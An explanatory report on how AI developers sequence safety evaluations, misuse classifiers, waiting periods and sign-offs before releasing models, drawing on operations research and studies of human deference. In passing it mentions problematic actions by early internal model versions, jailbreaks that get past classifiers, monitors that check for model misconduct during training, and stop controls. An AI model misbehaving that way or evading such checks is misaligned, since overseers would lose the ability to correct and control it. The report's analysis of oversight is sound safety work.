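# The order of safety checks and waiting periods before an AI model is released

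## How a model gets from training to release

Before an AI developer releases a new model to the public, it tries to find out whether the model could cause serious harm and whether the safeguards around it would hold. The developer uses automated tests and outside specialists to assess this, and then a person or committee decides whether to release the model. Developers began publishing their procedures in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for calling off a planned release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

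The policies differ in their wording, so this report defines four terms. A *gate* is a check a model must pass before moving to the next stage. The *gating order* is the sequence of gates, including which may run at the same time. A *sign-off* is a decision by a named person or committee that a model may proceed, and an *override* is a decision to let a model proceed even though it has not passed a gate.

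### From snapshot to general release

A typical pipeline has eight steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training snapshots | A training run | Saved versions of the model at different moments | The team that trains the model |
| Safety evaluations | Snapshots, some without safeguards | Scores and written findings on dangerous abilities and tendencies | Subject specialists, who judge what the results mean |
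| Internal deployment | An early version of the model | Staff reports and logs of the model's behaviour | Internal reviewers |
| Safeguards | Findings on what the model could help a user do | A release candidate: one snapshot together with its protections | Safety staff, who judge whether the protections suffice |
| Outside testing | Access to the model | Findings from people outside the company | The developer, which weighs them |
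| Sign-off | All findings so far, with colleagues' comments | Approval, refusal or a demand for more work | A senior officer or the executives |
| Staged release | The release candidate | Evidence from a small group of users | The developer |
| General release | The evidence from the earlier steps | A model open to any customer or to the public | The developer's leadership |

In practice the steps overlap. Claude Mythos Preview, a model developed by Anthropic, is a good example, partly because it never reached the last row. This account comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results published on 7 April.

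During training, Anthropic saved a series of snapshots of the model. It also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The company ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several snapshots and on the helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

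In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model and graders judge how far they got. Both take longer than an automated test, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It then compared the snapshot's automated test scores with those of the released model and concluded that the two matched in the abilities that bear on risk. That inference is reasonable, but the most labour-intensive evidence came from a version of the model that no customer would use.

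Anthropic began internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, on 24 February, after a 24-hour review that was the company's first of its kind. The system card followed six weeks later. During those weeks, Anthropic's testing showed a large increase in the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The card also describes problematic actions by early internal versions. Internal use therefore provides evidence about a model's safety, and it also needs a safety check before it starts.

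Using a model internally also has its own dangers. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI employees can give a model in internal use access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure.

The safeguards for Mythos Preview included automated filters against chemical and biological misuse, with exemptions for vetted users. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for cyberattack skills, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic included their results in its own risk assessment and made the release decision itself.

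Outside testing can also take place before a model is finished. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators receive access to snapshots, training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each needs. METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training. Findings at that stage can change how a model develops, which is hardly possible in the last week before launch.

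Mythos Preview then went to a limited number of partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity. This is a staged release, in which a small group gets access first and the developer widens access as evidence comes in, except that Anthropic decided against general release. According to a footnote in the card, that decision did not stem from the company's formal safety policy. Management chose to be stricter than the policy required.

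### Tests of the model and filters on its traffic

Two of the automated checks in this pipeline are easy to confuse. A *safety evaluation* tests a model for abilities and tendencies relevant to serious harm. Evaluators give the model tasks, score the results and record their findings. A *misuse classifier* is a separate automated system that detects, and may block, dangerous requests to a model or dangerous answers from it. It runs once people are using the model, on every conversation it covers.

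The plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), first published in October 2024, describes two sets of classifiers. The first scores the user's request and the model's answer in real time, updating the score as the model produces each piece of text. The second works afterwards and more slowly. An inexpensive model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The plan also includes rules about who gets access and a procedure for repairing the system when somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the protections.

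A completed evaluation therefore does not show whether the classifier works. Evaluators may know how much a model could help a would-be poisoner while the filter meant to block that help is still unfinished. The classifier needs its own tests, and its readiness is a separate condition for release.

The evaluation and safeguard checks affect each other. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applied the classifiers anyway. Anthropic notes that where such protections are already in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. A working safeguard can therefore make up for an inconclusive evaluation, but a model that an evaluation has shown to be dangerous still needs safeguards,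 however careful the evaluation was.

At OpenAI, the evaluation result also determines when safeguards are required. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" capability must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the Critical designation, its first, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

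Monitoring during training uses technology similar to misuse classifiers, but it checks for misconduct by the model itself rather than misuse by its users. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model handles. OpenAI wants them to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they add roughly 20% to the computing cost.

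### Who approves

Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the original 2023 policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Staff had to determine which level of protection each model required. They still have to say whether a model has crossed the listed thresholds, but the approvers now also judge a broader argument about overall risk and whether the benefits justify it.

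Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, bases approval on a Risk Report, which covers all the company's relevant models. The report is due every three to six months and is not tied to any one launch. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, learn of the decision afterwards.

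The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same dangers anyway.

A single model goes through a shorter process. For Mythos Preview, specialists documented their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determined how the model changed the analysis in the latest Risk Report. The officer is also responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. When full external review takes place, it comes late. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic would like external review to happen before the board's review and may require this later. For now, the two people whose approval ordinarily counts work for Anthropic.

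OpenAI's process is harder to describe because the company is changing it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced the last full version in April 2025. Under that version, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and may recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

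OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, but still applied the existing thresholds to Astra two weeks later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and reported that a framework to codify this was in progress. Its ideal is the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

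The fullest account of OpenAI's practice since then is *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review before it can enter either deployment stage. The post is vaguer than the 2025 text about who makes the decision. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but it is unclear which decisions must reach either body.

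There is also a dispute about who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR counts version 3.0 among the policies that set conditions for halting both deployment and development. In the framework's 2025 versions, Google's corporate governance bodies, rather than one named officer, judge whether the safety case is adequate and give approval.

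The role of safety specialists differs most between Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, a safety officer is one of the two people who sign a Risk Report, while under OpenAI's 2025 text the safety group advises the leadership, which may decide otherwise.

### Gates and waiting periods

A model gets through a gate only by passing its tests, however long they take. A *waiting period* is a fixed minimum time that must pass before the next step, whatever the tests show. It ends on a set date, even if nobody has learned anything in the meantime. A government review window is a waiting period if the model can be released as soon as the time is up.

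Announcements often blur the distinction between gates and waiting periods. OpenAI says in its November post that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This delay is a gate because it ends when the standards are met. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview combined elements of both, since the company set aside a fixed period and staff received the model only after the review had gone well.

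Deadlines can also be confused with waiting periods because both are given in days. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This deadline doesn't delay anything, whereas a waiting period sets the minimum time that must pass before the next step.

Gates and waiting periods fail in different ways. If a gate's test is too easy, a dangerous model can pass within the hour. A waiting period guarantees time that a launch date cannot shorten, but it doesn't ensure that anyone uses that time or acts on what they find.

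### Hosted models and downloadable weights

How much a developer must settle before release depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can instead publish the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can then run the model without the developer.

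Whoever runs the machines that serve a model can stop it. OpenAI has built what it calls a Control Room into its serving infrastructure, which can cut off further output to research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT之家 reports. A developer can also close an account, limit access to a few customers or withdraw a hosted model entirely. If a jailbreak appears, Anthropic's 2024 plan is to retrain the classifiers and, if a fix takes time, to change the model's standing instructions in the meantime. Withdrawing a model prevents further output, but it does not undo harm already done, and users keep the answers they already have.

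None of this works once people have downloaded the model's weights. The developer cannot recall the copies or count them. Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the developer's classifiers and train the model further until it no longer refuses. Tests on a helpful-only version therefore come closer to predicting what users of downloadable weights will eventually have. For a hosted model, the same tests show an upper limit that the safeguards should keep users from reaching.

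Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, but without anyone's approval, which is why Anthropic lists precautions against stolen weights alongside its classifiers. Staged release is also much less useful for published weights, because a single leak from the first group can make them available to everyone. The developer of a hosted model can leave some questions until the staged release, since it can restrict or withdraw access if the answers are bad, but a developer that publishes weights has to answer them beforehand.

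## When the order of checks changes the outcome

Suppose a model must pass three checks before release. If nobody changes the model between checks, and the judgement at one check doesn't depend on the results of another, the same models pass whatever the order of the checks. A model that would fail a cyberattack test fails it whether the test comes first or last. The order affects only how much testing the developer pays for before it learns that the model has failed.

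Database engineers face the same situation when they send a stream of records through several filters. In *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004) studied filters that can go in any order. A record passes only if every filter accepts it, so the order doesn't affect which records pass, but it can greatly affect how much processing is needed.

### The cheapest sequence

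Order affects cost because testing stops at the first rejection. Starting with a quick check that rejects many models saves the expense of running slower checks on them. In 1959 a researcher named Price proposed finding the cheapest sequence of factory inspections by calculating the cost of every possible sequence. That is easy with three checks, which allow six sequences, but ten checks allow more than 3.6 million.

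In 1960, L. G. Mitten proved a shortcut for ordering checks, which Grieshop quotes in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972). The shortcut is to run the checks in rising order of each one's cost divided by the probability that it rejects. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits Boothroyd and Kadane with reaching the same result independently.

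The proof compares two neighbouring checks. Let check 1 cost c₁ and reject a share r₁ of models, and let check 2 cost c₂ and reject r₂. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ per model on average, because only models that pass check 1 go on to check 2. The reverse order costs c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁. Check 1 should therefore go first when c₁/r₁ is smaller than c₂/r₂. Swapping the two doesn't affect the cost of any other check, so a developer can lower the total cost of any sequence that breaks this rule by swapping neighbours that are out of order.

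In an invented example, check A takes 1 day and rejects 5% of models, B takes 10 days and rejects 20%, and C takes 3 days and rejects 30%. Dividing each check's days by the fraction it rejects gives 20 for A, 50 for B and 10 for C, so the fastest order on average is C, A, B. Every model spends 3 days in C, the 70% that pass spend 1 day in A, and the 66.5% that pass both spend 10 days in B, for an average of 10.35 days. The opposite order, B, A, C, averages 13.08 days. In either order, 53.2% of models pass all three checks.

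Those averages include models that drop out early. A model that passes every check spends 14 days in testing regardless of the order, so a developer confident of passing gains little from reordering the checks.

The rule also needs rejection probabilities, which Agnetis and colleagues assume can be drawn from sources such as historical data. A factory may inspect thousands of similar parts, but an AI developer releases only a few models that differ from one another, so it may have to guess. Rough guesses are enough in the example, because C stays first as long as it rejects more than 15% of models, and B stays last unless it rejects more than half. For cases where the guesses matter more, *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) develops methods for choosing the order with the lowest worst-case cost when the probabilities are uncertain.

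Mitten's rule assumes that the checks are statistically independent, which is often doubtful. A test of chemical knowledge and a test of laboratory planning probably reject many of the same models. The order still doesn't affect which models pass, but once a model has passed the first test, the second is less likely to reject it. Babu and colleagues suggest choosing, at each step, the check that rejects the most remaining models per unit of time. They show that the total time stays within a small constant factor of the minimum. Ünlüyurt (2025) explains in *Sequential testing problem* that finding the minimum for dependent tests is computationally hard in general. However, a developer with six checks has only 720 orders to compare.

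### Where the assumptions fail

Real pipelines break the assumptions in four ways: a later judge sees earlier results, the model changes between checks, an early approval creates commitments, and a deadline cuts short whichever check comes last. In each case, the order of the checks can change which models the developer releases.

Human approvers usually see test results before they decide. In the Swiss open-model project described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, the release decision is informed by the full manual evaluation report and a recommendation from the safety and security lead. Suppose an automated test rejects 30% of models, and a panel rejects 20% when it doesn't know the test result but only 10% when it knows a model has passed. Then 56% of models pass both checks if the panel goes first, and 63% pass if the automated test goes first.

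The numbers alone don't show which order is better. The panel may be less strict because the automated test has settled its concerns, in which case the extra approvals could be correct. Or its members may be deferring to a score that missed something. Experiments are needed to find out how much people defer.

The model can also change between checks. Say version 1 passes a biology test on Monday, engineers retrain it on Wednesday to fix a coding fault, and version 2 passes a cyberattack test on Friday. Both tests have a recorded pass, but neither version has passed both. If the biology test had come last, engineers would have run it on version 2, and the result might have blocked its release.

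A small repair can have wide effects. Research cited in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited kind of material, can weaken a model's safety training or cause misbehaviour far outside that material. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the configuration people will use, because stored memory, rules for using tools, and workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

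Under Mitten's rule, testing ends when an item is rejected, but a developer will often repair a model that fails and test it again. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the rule to manufactured items that can be reworked a limited number of times. With an AI model, though, the repair may undo an earlier pass, so the developer may have to repeat every check. If a model fails C once and passes everything after a repair, running C first takes 3 days to find the fault and 14 for a full round, or 17 days plus the repair. Running C last takes two full rounds, or 28 days plus the repair. This is a good reason to run checks early if they are likely to force a change.

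Developers need records to know which check results still apply. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a 2026 paper about robots, proposes recording which checks ran on which versions and marking results as stale when a version they depend on changes. The idea comes from a review of past failures, and testing it over several generations of a machine remains an open problem.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers who publish results on chemical and biological risk to identify which tested version, if any, was identical to the deployed one, and which versions had the full safeguards. If they didn't test the final version, the standard asks them to estimate how its abilities differ from those of the versions they tested.

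Developers' own rules can be much looser. One company writes in its framework, "We typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." A model nearing the end of training may still change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 0% for evaluation frequency because it sets no interval between evaluations, in time or computing power.

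An early approval can change the final decision even when every test result stays the same. Suppose executives give a *provisional sign-off*, an approval conditional on good results from the remaining tests. The company then announces a launch date, and customers sign contracts. A late test suggests a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. Delaying the release to investigate would have cost $5 million before the announcement, and the executives would have waited. Now it would cost $20 million, so they release the model.

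A clear failure might still stop a launch that the developer has already committed to. Such commitments have the most influence when a result leaves room for judgement, as the results of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk tests of Mythos Preview did.

### What a deadline removes

In Agnetis and colleagues' mathematical model, every test must finish by the deadline, but a company with a launch date can also release without the last result. Suppose the developer in the example launches any model that has not failed a check by the end of day 13. A full sequence takes 14 days, so one check is always unfinished.

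| Order | Average days of testing with no deadline | Unfinished on day 13 | Share of models released | Released models that would fail the missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 10.35 | B | 66.5% | 20% |
| A, C, B | 10.50 | B | 66.5% | 20% |
| C, B, A | 10.56 | A | 56% | 5% |
| A, B, C | 12.78 | C | 76% | 30% |
| B, C, A | 12.96 | A | 56% | 5% |
| B, A, C | 13.08 | C | 76% | 30% |

With the order that is fastest on average, one in five released models would have failed B. Swapping A and B adds about a fifth of a day to the average time and reduces that share to one in twenty. The fastest order saves very little time for the risk it adds.

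Mitten's rule puts tests with a low ratio of time to rejection rate first, so it tends to push slow checks towards the end unless they reject a great many models. Checks at the end are the ones likely to be skipped if a deadline is close. For AI models, the slow checks include red-teaming and uplift trials. A developer that leaves them until last may, under time pressure, release a model based on quick automated scores.

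A deadline can also shorten a check. Short testing periods help developers meet release dates, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that they leave evaluators too little time to design robust tests or bring out a model's full abilities.

*Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018) explains that software testers may run the tests most likely to fail first, so that the most useful ones have finished if testing stops early. For AI releases, the severity of a missed fault also matters. Ordering checks by likelihood of failure would usually put a check that rejects only 1% of models near the end, even if it guards against the worst possible harm. A developer that might run out of time should run such a check early, even if this makes testing less efficient.

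### Running the checks in parallel

If A, B and C start together, all three finish in 10 days, so a model that passes all three finishes 4 days sooner than in any sequence. But every model then needs 14 days of test work, compared with an average of 10.35 in the sequence that needs the least. If the developer stops all the tests at the first rejection, the average falls to about 11.5 days of work, spread over about 7.6 calendar days.

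Agnetis and colleagues prove that when the cost of testing is all that counts, a deadline is the only reason to run tests at the same time. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) also includes the cost of waiting, in a model of an engineer looking for the best of several designs. In this model, it is better to run tests in sequence when they are expensive and in parallel when they are slow. With N designs, testing all of them at once is best when one test costs no more than 1/N of the cost of waiting for a round of results. For example, if there are ten designs and waiting for a round costs $1 million, it is best to test them all at once when each test costs $100,000 or less.

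The engineer can stop after finding one good design, while a model must pass every check before release, so those exact thresholds don't apply here. The trade-off between delay and unnecessary testing still does. For example, a developer racing a competitor may prefer some unnecessary testing to a few days' delay.

Parallel testing solves several of the problems above. All the testers can work on the same snapshot, and if the developer keeps the results separate until everyone has reported, no team has to see another's result before reaching a judgement. The slowest check also starts on the first day, but it can still miss a deadline. If the launch were on day 8, for example, B would be unfinished.

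Testers also lose the chance to learn from one another when checks run at the same time. Loch and colleagues point out that an engineer who commits to all the tests at once can't use the result of one test to plan the next. Red-teamers who know that a model did well on virology questions can spend more time on virology, but if they start on the same day as the automated tests, they have to guess where to look.

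Some checks can't start at the same time. Before the new model is ready, engineers can test how a misuse classifier handles dangerous requests on an older snapshot. They can't test it fully until the model is final, because the new model may phrase dangerous answers differently or respond to a jailbreak that the older one resisted. If the classifier fails and the engineers retrain the model to compensate, they may have to repeat the other evaluations.

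With a mixed schedule, the developer could shorten the wait by running B on an early snapshot while training continues, then running A and C together on the release candidate. The final round would take only 3 days, but B's result would be for an older version. Comparing the two versions' automated scores, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, only partly addresses this problem, because a new fault that only a red-teamer would notice might not change the scores.

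## Should people sign off before the automated results are in?

"Early sign-off" can mean two things. A reviewer can record a judgement early, writing down on Monday whether a model looks safe, and a committee then decides about release on Friday, when the test scores are in. Or the committee can give permission early, approving the release on Monday, and someone then has to withdraw the approval if Friday's scores are bad.

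Asking reviewers for their judgement before the automated results are in can improve a review, though probably not by much. Letting them approve the release that early weakens the review unless bad results would still stop the release just as reliably.

### Recording a judgement early

The argument for early judgement is that a score can't influence an opinion the reviewer wrote down before seeing it. People defer to scores, like the panel in the earlier example that rejected fewer models once it knew they had passed an automated test. If the panel relaxes because it trusts the score, the developer gets something closer to one check than two.

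Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, 19 of whom completed the study. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and put a red triangle next to any it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's estimates together. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the estimates and could change their answers. The researchers counted a finding as truly present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had previously labelled the X-ray had reported it.

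Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start agreed with it on 91% of possible findings, compared with 89% for those who judged first. Both figures look high because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of possible findings, so a radiologist who reported nothing would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. The gap was wider among flagged findings. Radiologists reported 71% of these when they saw the AI's output immediately and 65% when they judged first.

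The best evidence that radiologists deferred to the AI comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off, where a small difference in the AI's confidence determined whether the red triangle appeared. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Those who made their own judgment first reported 25% and 40%. This second group rarely changed its answers, so part of the increase probably came from the X-rays themselves, but the triangle seems to have added to it.

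Deferring to the AI made radiologists more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were 96% accurate when it was right, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its output immediately were 62% accurate, compared with 66% for those who judged first. Across all findings, one group was 91% accurate and the other 90%, a difference too small for this study to distinguish from chance.

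In a release decision, the worry is that people will overlook a danger because the automated test found none. The closest equivalent in the radiology study is a finding that the AI didn't flag. The two groups reported 7% and 8% of these findings, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that an alarm leads people to see a problem than that an all-clear leads them to miss one.

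Deference was also weaker when more was at stake. The two groups' reporting rates differed by 2 percentage points (67% and 65%) for flagged findings that needed immediate medical care, and by 11 points (76% and 65%) for less urgent ones. Release approvers might likewise defer less when the risks are severe. However, the researchers decided to make this comparison after seeing their main results, and the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

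Judging first also had a drawback. After seeing the AI's estimates, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They kept about 95% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, even though it was more accurate overall (94% versus 90%). When they reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they also wanted a second opinion less often than the other group did (9% of the time versus 22%). Writing down an opinion first may protect reviewers from a misleading score, but it can also make them slower to learn from an accurate one.

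Judging first didn't take noticeably longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

Earlier experiments with members of the public also gave mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues. Green and Chen found that people made slightly better predictions when they committed to an answer before seeing an algorithm's advice. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first. An earlier study by Fogliato and two other researchers detected no difference in how much people deferred to the advice or how well they performed.

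### What forensic laboratories do

Itiel Dror, who studies bias in forensic work, helped develop *linear sequential unmasking*, a method for controlling the order in which forensic examiners see evidence. The examiner starts with the trace from the crime scene, such as a blurred fingerprint, and notes its features before seeing the suspect's print. An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may start looking for its features in the blurred one. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI Laboratory adopted a more linear approach after wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield, partly in response to an official finding about the role of circular reasoning in that error.

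According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the method also limits the changes that examiners may make to their first analysis once they have seen the suspect's print, and they should document any changes they make.

Context can sway forensic examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners who heard about an erroneous match in an earlier evaluation tended to abandon their own previous decision that two prints matched. These studies show bias, but they don't establish that changing the order of information makes examiners more accurate. The experiment also used information that was irrelevant to the prints, whereas a test score is relevant to whether a model is safe. *Biased and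 Biasing* argues that relevant information can bias people too, so the method delays such information instead of withholding it.

Human opinions don't always need to come before machine results. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method in which examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A raw test score may do well on all three criteria. A colleague's conclusion that the model has passed is more likely to bias the reviewer. A developer could therefore show reviewers records of the model's behaviour first, then the scores, and finally the specialists' interpretation of them.

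Reviewers also can't tell from a launch plan how much a model would help someone make a virus. Before the results arrive, they can assess which harms are plausible and whether the planned safeguards address them, and write down which results would make them refuse to sign off.

OpenAI does a version of this in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", performance levels that the company chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Choosing the level beforehand makes a high score harder to dismiss. OpenAI still weighs other evidence, such as how sound the test was, before deciding whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

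The forensic method's limit on later changes would be dangerous if a developer copied it unchanged, because a reviewer who first favoured release would find it harder to oppose it later. It would be safer to let reviewers become more cautious freely, and to ask for written reasons when they move towards release. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for written reasons or a second expert's opinion when a radiologist disagrees with the AI on a critical finding. The same rule could apply when a release reviewer's first judgement conflicts with the test results.

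### Granting permission early

Signing off early saves time. The three checks in the earlier example take 14 days when they run one after another. Suppose that launch preparations, including documentation and server capacity, take another 10 days. If they start after the last result, the release comes on day 24. If a provisional sign-off lets them start on day 4, everything can be ready on day 14.

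Delay can also be dangerous. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a compulsory wait with an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a corrected one that could counter it, an auditor could authorise early use of the corrected model for that purpose only. A standards or legislative body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. Such an emergency is a much better reason for early permission than a launch date.

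In an ordinary launch, a developer can get most of the time savings of early sign-off without approving anything. Staff can write documentation and reserve servers for a model that might never be released. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold, even if nobody has formally determined that it does. If the model turns out to be less capable, the company has wasted some work. Announcing a date or signing a contract is different, because the developer then loses something by stopping the launch.

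An early decision can also make the rules stricter, as when OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical before further tests confirmed it. If those tests had contradicted the warning, the company would have been too careful for a few weeks, whereas a mistaken provisional sign-off may let a dangerous model reach customers.

### How much a late finding can prevent

A short formula shows what early permission puts at risk. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that testing finds the flaw, and *q* the chance that the finding stops the release. Testing prevents the harm only if it finds the flaw and the finding stops the release, which happens with probability *dq*. The chance of shipping the flaw is therefore

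*p*(1 − *dq*).

Suppose 5% of models have a serious flaw and testing finds 80% of those flaws. If every finding stops the release, the chance of releasing a seriously flawed model is 1%. If only half of the findings do, it rises to 3%. If none do, it is 5%, the same as with no testing. Each drop of ten percentage points in *q*, the share of findings that stop the release, adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

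Better tests can't make up for ignored findings. If findings stop the release only half the time (*q* = 50%), even a test that found every flaw would leave a risk of 2.5%, compared with 1% for an imperfect test whose findings always stop the release.

Early judgement mainly affects *d*, while early permission affects *q*. Suppose independent reviewers find a quarter of the flaws that the automated tests miss. This raises *d* from 80% to 85% and, if every finding still stops the release, cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Now suppose the reviewers also grant permission at their early meeting, and this lowers *q* from 100% to 90%. The risk is then about 1.2%, which is higher than it would have been without the meeting. The meeting reduces the risk only if *q* stays above about 94%.

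### Does early permission make findings easier to ignore?

The usual psychological argument against early sign-off is based on *escalation of commitment*, people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action that they were responsible for choosing. Barry Staw described it in 1976 after an experiment on investment decisions. If it applies to releases, an executive who has approved a model will be less persuaded by a bad result than one who hasn't yet decided.

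Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to replicate the study, lists one mixed outcome and one failure. In the failed replication, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers found no sign of escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered replication, found partial support for Staw.

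That is weak support for a rule about billion-dollar product launches. The radiologists' reluctance to revise their provisional diagnoses is consistent with Staw's result, but they had no money or reputation invested in those diagnoses, so the cause may be different. Fogliato and colleagues also mention research by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing had led to better outcomes. An approver who expects such regret might avoid reversing a sign-off.

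Early permission can lower *q* even if approvers have no psychological bias, because commitments made after it can raise the cost of a delay. In the earlier example, the launch announcement raised that cost from $5 million to $20 million. Any finding with an expected cost between those two figures would have stopped the release before the announcement but not after it.

This argument doesn't apply if the provisional sign-off stays private and nobody makes commitments because of it. It can apply even without an early sign-off, since a company can announce a release date before any approver has met. Its force depends on how much the developer would lose by stopping when the result arrives.

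Developers do sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models despite what its chief executive called "costly delays", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. But these cases are little help in estimating *q*, because that also requires knowing how often developers received a worrying result and released the model anyway, which they have little reason to publicise. Anthropic's pause was also a general policy decision, not a response to one late test.

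### Approvals that lapse automatically

Supporters of provisional sign-off can reply that the approval should end automatically if a result is bad or missing, so nobody would have to persuade the executives to withdraw it. The model would then stay at its current stage unless it received a new approval.

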